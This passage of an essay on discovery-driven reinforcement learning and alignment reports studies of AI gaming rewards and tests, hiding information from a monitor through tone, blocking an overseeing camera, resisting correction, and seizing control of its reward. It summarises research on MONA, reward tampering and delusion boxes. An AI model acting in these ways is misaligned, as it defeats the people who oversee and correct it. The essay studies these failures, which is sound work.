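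A much larger search by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), published in *Nature*, produced a rule called DiscoRL. The rule is a neural network, called the meta-network, that starts with random weights, so at first agents learn in random ways. A large population of agents uses it, each in its own environment. The program estimates how changes to the meta-network would affect the agents' performance and adjusts it to improve that performance. The agents also make predictions that people have given no meaning, and the meta-network determines what these come to represent.

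The researchers discovered one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of environments not used in the search, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added these collections to the search to discover a second version, Disco103, and tested both versions on three further games, including NetHack. They report that DiscoRL matched or outperformed the best existing methods on a number of benchmarks, and that it improved as they made the set of environments larger and more varied. The tests on unfamiliar environments matter most because a rule that did well only on Atari might be specific to those games.

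Some of the agents' unlabelled predictions turned out to be about large rewards in the near future and how varied the agent's choices would soon be, though the designers had not specified either. The meta-network therefore contains knowledge about learning that its designers did not have when they built it, and they have to study it to find out what it does.

DiscoRL still depended on people for the environments and their rewards, most of which came from games made for human players or for testing AI. People also decided that agents would have policies and make predictions, designed the networks, and chose the method for improving the meta-network. DiscoRL applies Sutton's preference for discovery over built-in knowledge to the learning algorithm. Other researchers bring human knowledge back at this stage by asking a language model to propose code for the algorithm. *How Should We Meta-Learn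 Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with other ways of discovering learning algorithms.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search in 1997, are the usual argument against the idea that a long enough search could remove the designer's contribution completely. They show that all search methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem, if each problem counts equally and no method tries the same thing twice.

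Suppose an agent has three possible actions, and each either works or doesn't. There are eight possible worlds, from one where every action works to one where none does. In six of these worlds, an agent that can try two different actions will find one that works, whatever rule it uses to choose them. If the first action fails, each of the others still works in half of the remaining worlds, so the failure doesn't help the agent choose what to try next.

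The theorems imply that no learning rule is best everywhere. An agent that learns faster than blind search in some worlds must do worse in others, so its success depends on how well its learning rule fits its world. This is true whether people invent the rule or machines discover it. DiscoRL can work well in new games because those games have something in common with the ones used to discover it.

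The theorems are compatible with an agent going beyond its designer. They average over a collection of worlds in which past experience is useless, and in those worlds the designer's experience would be useless too. Real environments have regularities, for example that similar actions usually have similar results. A learning rule that relies on such regularities can succeed in many domains whose details the designer doesn't know. The theorems also don't imply that a person has to supply the rule. Evolution produced animals that learn, and a machine search can adapt a learning rule to a set of environments without anyone stating what those environments have in common.

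The objection that the designer's knowledge has only moved is therefore correct, but it doesn't separate knowledge of a domain from knowledge of how to learn. Domain knowledge includes facts such as that a certain wall opens after three pushes, while knowledge of how to learn includes the principle that trying neglected actions is useful. An agent can use what its designer knows about learning to discover facts about the domain that the designer never knew. The theorems show that an agent needs some knowledge of how to learn, or at least a rule that happens to suit its world, but they don't show that it needs to be given any domain knowledge.

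The boundary between the two is not sharp, since "location matters" is both a fact about mazes and advice about what to explore. One test is to move the agent to a different environment and see what remains useful. Sorg and colleagues did this with the bird that avoided places it predicted badly. They moved it to a grid where a giant fan, not a dark room, made the direct route unreliable. A map of the dark room would have been no help there, but the reward tuned for the dark room still worked well. With it, the bird ate 0.0782 worms per step, almost as many as with a reward tuned for the fan (0.0806) and more than twice as many as with a reward only for eating (0.0335).

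## What does it mean for alignment if an agent goes beyond its designer's understanding?

An agent that discovers facts its designer never knew is helpful only if it uses them for something the designer wants. Researchers call the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend alignment. When an agent goes beyond its designer's understanding, three separate questions arise:

- Does it perform better?
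- Can people verify that it does?
- Does it want what they want, so that it would keep pursuing their aims in situations that training never covered?

An agent that gets out of the maze with the swinging panel in eight moves instead of fourteen performs better, and the designer can verify this by counting the moves. The third question remains open, because if the building also had a glass door near the start, the same exit reward would favour breaking it to save a few more moves, and a designer who hadn't thought of the door would have set no penalty for that. The finding that strong students outperformed their weak supervisors also answers the first question but not the third.

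### Wanted and unwanted surprises

A weakly encoded signal leaves the agent free to choose its method. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of what can happen with that freedom, all from researchers who used simulated evolution. Simulated evolution differs from reinforcement learning, but its fitness score works much like an outcome reward because the search keeps whatever scores highest.

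Some of the surprises were better solutions than the researchers had expected.

- A search for ways to make a six-legged robot walk covered every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that no robot could walk with its feet never touching the ground. The search found one that flipped over and walked on its elbows.
- Simulated organisms earned points for following a trail and lost points for stepping off it, but couldn't sense where it ended. The researchers expected one wasted step at the end. One organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly in time.
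- Two-wheeled robots learned to reach a light by spinning towards it. This looked inefficient, but it worked at higher speeds than the textbook design and got stuck in corners less often.

Other surprises were useless or worse.

- In 1994, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would learn to walk. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over.
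- A system for repairing faulty programs had to fix one that sorted lists. It made the program return an empty list, which the tests accepted because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, an evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave full marks to every candidate.
- Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutant organisms that copied themselves faster than their parents, so he tested each mutant separately. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it. When he made the test look like their normal environment, they performed the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so that some passed the test and copied faster afterwards.

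The search worked the same way in both lists. It found something with a high score that the researchers hadn't thought of, and they decided afterwards whether they liked it. That decision can be difficult. One system solved a logic problem with fewer rules than seemed possible, and the researchers suspected a cheat until they checked every possible input and found all the answers correct. In another experiment, researchers disabled a robot's gripper to see how it would move a box without grasping it. The robot learned to hit the box in a way that forced the gripper open. That defeated the purpose of the experiment, but it would have pleased someone who only needed the box moved.

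Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often each kind of surprise occurs. But they think the most common source of surprises is probably scores that fail to capture what the researcher wanted.

Observers have also reported reward hacking in recent language models, including reasoning models released in 2025 such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some Claude agents also took shortcuts of this kind in the 2026 work on weak supervision. There may be other cases that nobody has noticed.

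### Tampering with the reward

Sims's creatures scored highly on a measure that worked exactly as he had written it, but the program that deleted the answer files interfered with the measure itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) call this reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, and divide it into two kinds. An agent can change the function that calculates its reward. For example, an agent that gets its updates over a wireless connection could send itself a new function that always gives the maximum reward. An agent can also change the information that the function receives, as the program did when it deleted the files.

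In the paper's terms, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. A capable enough agent can therefore have a reason to tamper without any malice, even when the reward describes the task perfectly.

Everitt and colleagues look for designs that remove an agent's reason to replace its reward function. In one of them, the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function. A future in which it has replaced that function and neglected the task scores badly, so the agent gains nothing by replacing it. This works well if the current function is right, but if it is wrong, the agent may have a reason to stop people from correcting it.

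A designer could instead try to block every way of tampering, but that requires thinking of them all. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that no designer can do this for a sufficiently advanced agent. Suppose the agent learns, correctly, that its reward depends on which key a person presses on a certain computer. If it can find a plan for taking control of that key and keeping people away from it, that plan will bring more reward than doing its assigned task, however well. The argument concerns an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show when a real system would reach this point. But the danger grows as an agent gets better at finding plans its designer has missed, which is the same ability that makes it useful for discovery.

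### Supervising the process

If an agent's result can mislead people, they can check the steps that led to it. Outcome supervision rewards only the final result, while process supervision rewards each step that looks right to a reviewer. In the base model's solution to the town residents problem, two mistakes cancelled out, so it gets full marks under outcome supervision. A careful reviewer checking each step would mark both mistakes.

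This makes the signal more strongly encoded, because the reviewer has to know what a good step looks like. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that it also doesn't prevent all reward hacking. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent still adds up the rewards for all its steps, so it learns a process that looks good to the reviewer and also leads to a high reward at the end, even if the process earns that reward in a way the reviewer would object to but can't see.

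The paper distinguishes hacks that take one step from those that take several. Sycophancy, in which a chat assistant tells users what they already believe, takes one step. Blocking a camera and later breaking a rule unseen takes two, and the first may look harmless.

The proposed method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is meant to prevent the second kind. Instead of the whole return, the agent maximises at each step i only

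rᵢ + aᵢ

where rᵢ is the reward for that step and aᵢ is an overseer's approval. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be later on, without waiting to see what actually happens. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing from preparing a trick whose reward arrives at a later step.

### Three tests of MONA

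Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each, both agents got the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether later rewards influenced what they learned to do in earlier steps.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Suppose the problem is to decide whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. Ten tests that use only such triangles are all correct, and a program that always answers yes will pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests of this kind. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards and wrote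 better programs.

In the second, the model decided on loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the rewritten text. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had hidden the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the same income and expenses left very little to spare. When they changed the nationalities throughout the data but kept the old answers, this model's score dropped sharply. The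 MONA model's score stayed the same, at about the best level possible without using nationality.

One experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide what it was doing. The researchers had reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality, but it still used the hidden code. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment still shows that a model can learn to pass itself hidden information when this raises its reward.

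The third setting was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the episode when it detected the first. Pushing in one box in 15 steps gives a return of 0.85, while blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both, in 40 steps total, gives 1.60. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, and the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the MONA agent had to plan a few steps ahead to solve the task at all. Even with large errors, they could find a planning distance at which it worked well and did not block the camera.

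The researchers built these settings to invite reward hacking, and the two with language models had only two steps. For the programming test, they told the model to be a bad programmer, because it was already so good that it had little room to learn. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always find the hack. In a fourth setting, described in an appendix, two agents could have earned more by secretly agreeing on who would win each auction. The agents tried several ways of doing this but settled on honest bidding.

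In a further test, the protection failed when the researchers replaced the overseer's approval with a measured result. They had a fixed copy of the model decide each loan and used its score as the approval. The trained model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through its tone. With MONA, the overseer therefore has to make the kind of judgement that Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, and ignore the grounded reward they recommend.

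### What the limit costs

MONA keeps a limit of judgement by design. In the maze, the designer would approve of steps along the familiar route and think that pushing a wall wastes a move. Even if the agent pushed through the panel by accident during training, the reward at the exit would not make it more likely to push next time, because MONA doesn't carry rewards back to earlier steps. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit, and say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

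An agent trained this way can still outdo its overseer to some extent. The paper proves that if the approval is the true value of letting an expert take over after the agent's action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. It improves on the expert by choosing better at each step. The proof requires the expert to be right about how well things would go from there, and the designer of the maze is wrong about this.

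The argument for accepting this tradeoff is that most work is unlike Go, where a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward may be faulty, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which. Adding a monitor and penalising whatever it catches can make this worse, because the agent may learn to avoid the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. In January 2025, they didn't recommend MONA for existing systems, because they thought people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They wanted the method to be ready for systems where people no longer can.

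Competition may make the limit hard to keep. If one company's agents can learn only what an overseer approves in advance, and a rival's agents learn from results, the rival's agents will find some valuable strategies that the first company's never will. Customers can see that advantage but not the hidden failures that the first company avoided. The programming test suggests that companies would choose badly even without a rival, because the agent with the higher measured reward wrote the worse programs. But the test also shows that MONA can lose less than its lower reward suggests, since some of the reward it gives up doesn't reflect better work.

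The second difficulty is that the overseer's approval can be mistaken. MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step, such as sycophancy or a program that hard-codes the expected answer to each test. The agent still benefits from making an action look more useful to the overseer than it is. Shorter steps are easier to check but leave the agent less freedom, and the overseer might be unable to evaluate even a short step by a far more capable agent.

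An overseer who understands more can approve more, and studying the agent's behaviour may help. Grandmasters learned at least some of AlphaZero's ideas by studying its play. Farquhar and colleagues also consider having overseers ask a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes, to estimate how useful an action will be. But traders in the loan example might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and bet accordingly. The overseer would then reward the hack without knowing that it existed.

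### Would feedback from users be enough?

Silver and Sutton would let agents learn from results and have users correct the reward, as in their example of a fitness plan based on heart rate, sleep and steps. They expect a small amount of this feedback to be enough to identify and correct any misalignment.

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that agents of this kind could become very powerful but thinks the plan for controlling them would fail. Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on such agents, says he has no good plan either.

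Part of Byrnes's objection is about reward hacking. If steps are measured by a fitness tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint-shaking machine. It could also raise all the signals by forcing the user to exercise. Byrnes agrees that today, when users complain about such behavior, the reward can be changed to correct it. He expects this to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction, because it will then try to avoid being corrected, perhaps by behaving well until nobody can switch it off.

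The objection also applies to the agent's goals, which can differ from what the reward favours. An agent that plans ahead usually chooses between plans by its own learned estimate of their value, since the real reward arrives only after it has acted. Training brings the estimate close to the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug that would be highly rewarding, because they judge the plan by what they value now. An agent might avoid a change to its reward for the same reason. Discovery involves unfamiliar plans, on which the agent's estimate has been tested least, and the user's feedback may come too late if a plan can't be undone.

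Byrnes also points out that a language model learns to behave by predicting human writing, so it picks up a good deal of ordinary human decency along with human habits of thought. An agent that learns mainly from its own experience would not pick up this decency. It could learn in great detail how people feel and what they want, and use that knowledge only to get its reward. The human examples that narrow an agent's search may therefore be one reason today's models usually treat people well.

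Byrnes concludes that if a powerful agent of this type seemed kind, we could be nearly certain it was pretending. This conclusion is much stronger than his argument supports. He gives good reasons why the proposed reward wouldn't reliably produce concern for people, but they don't establish what the agent would learn to want instead. Nobody has built the agents he describes, and he relies heavily on a comparison with the human brain.

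On a more optimistic view, developers will have to solve much of this problem anyway, because an agent that cheats whenever it can isn't much use. If training can teach a model to get mathematics right, it can presumably also teach it that lying is wrong. This is plausible when people can recognise the lie, but it helps less when they can't understand the agent's work. In that case, the Alignment Research Center's worry about models that report what people believe applies. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes also doubts that AI systems that help supervise other AI systems will be enough for the kind of agent he expects.

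### Would an agent that seeks knowledge be safer?

If agents tamper because it brings them reward, an agent whose goal is to learn about the world may have less reason to deceive itself. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines this idea with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace any of its observations, including its reward. The table shows what four idealised agents would do after learning that the box exists.

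| What the agent seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Shows itself the maximum reward at every step |
| A goal, defined by what it observes | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions | Shows itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge | Avoids using it constantly |

The calculation for the first agent is short. Let p be the probability, in its view, that the box works, and r the average reward it would otherwise get in a world with a box. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent assumes the best possible reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

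p > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the agent has to be about 67% sure. The agent that seeks correct predictions ends up much like Wang's language agents, which became perfectly predictable and stopped succeeding at their tasks.

The knowledge-seeking agent starts with a list of possible worlds, each with a probability, and tries to rule out as many as it can. Its utility is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the total starting probability of the worlds that fit its history h. Suppose there are eight equally likely worlds. At first they all fit, so the utility is −1. An experiment that rules out four of them raises it to −0.5, and two more such experiments raise it to −0.125. If the agent programs the box to show it a false result, it already knows what it will see. No world is ruled out, and the utility doesn't change.

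This is an advantage over the other three agents, but the result has limits. Ring and Orseau give arguments, not full proofs, and no computer could run their agents. Their formula also assumes worlds without chance. If the worlds included a fair coin, each toss would halve ρ(h) whichever way it landed, and the agent could raise its utility by watching coin tosses forever, as curious agents do with a noisy television. In 2013, Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined a knowledge-seeking agent for worlds with chance. It maximises information gain, so it gets no utility from noise, and they proved that it learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take.

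Ring and Orseau also considered worlds that can alter the agent's own program. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box already has the highest possible reward, so all it has left to do is protect itself. Under certain conditions, the best such agent acts exactly like one whose only goal is survival. The knowledge-seeking agent still behaves as intended, though the risk of being altered makes it more cautious.

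None of this makes a knowledge-seeking agent safe for people. It may have good reasons to deceive others even though it has no reason to deceive itself. Its utility depends only on what it finds out, so it values a harmful experiment as much as a harmless one that rules out the same worlds. It could learn more with more energy, equipment and freedom from interference, so it has much the same reason to seek power that Cohen and colleagues see in a reward-seeking agent. If it found people interesting because they are complicated, it would have a reason to experiment on them as well as to preserve them. Ring and Orseau show that the agent keeps caring about the real world, but it could do that without caring what happens to anyone in it.

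A designer also can't simply add a task reward to make the agent useful. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box because observations it produces for itself would teach it nothing. If its utility also includes an observed reward, the box can raise that reward, and the agent has to weigh false reward against further knowledge. If the bonus for knowledge fades as the agent learns, as exploration bonuses usually should, the false reward eventually outweighs it and the agent uses the box.

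Another approach is to base the agent's utility on the state of the world instead of its observations. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes calculating utility from the agent's own model of its environment. Falsified observations then bring no benefit, because the agent's model includes the fact that it falsified them. Hibbard notes that this requires an accurate model, but thinks an agent without one would have simpler and more serious problems. The approach is harder to apply to an agent that goes beyond its designer's understanding, because the designer has to identify what utility should depend on within a model that may describe the world in terms no person understands.

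Cohen and colleagues use the search for knowledge more cautiously. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI, works in a sealed room with a human operator. An episode ends when the operator leaves, and the agent receives no reward for that episode afterward, so it gains nothing by influencing the outside world. It explores more often when it expects to learn more, but a human mentor chooses the actions whenever it explores. Cohen and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor while asking for help less and less. The guarantee doesn't require the agent to outperform its mentor, so an agent that always took the mentor's fourteen-move route through the maze would satisfy it.
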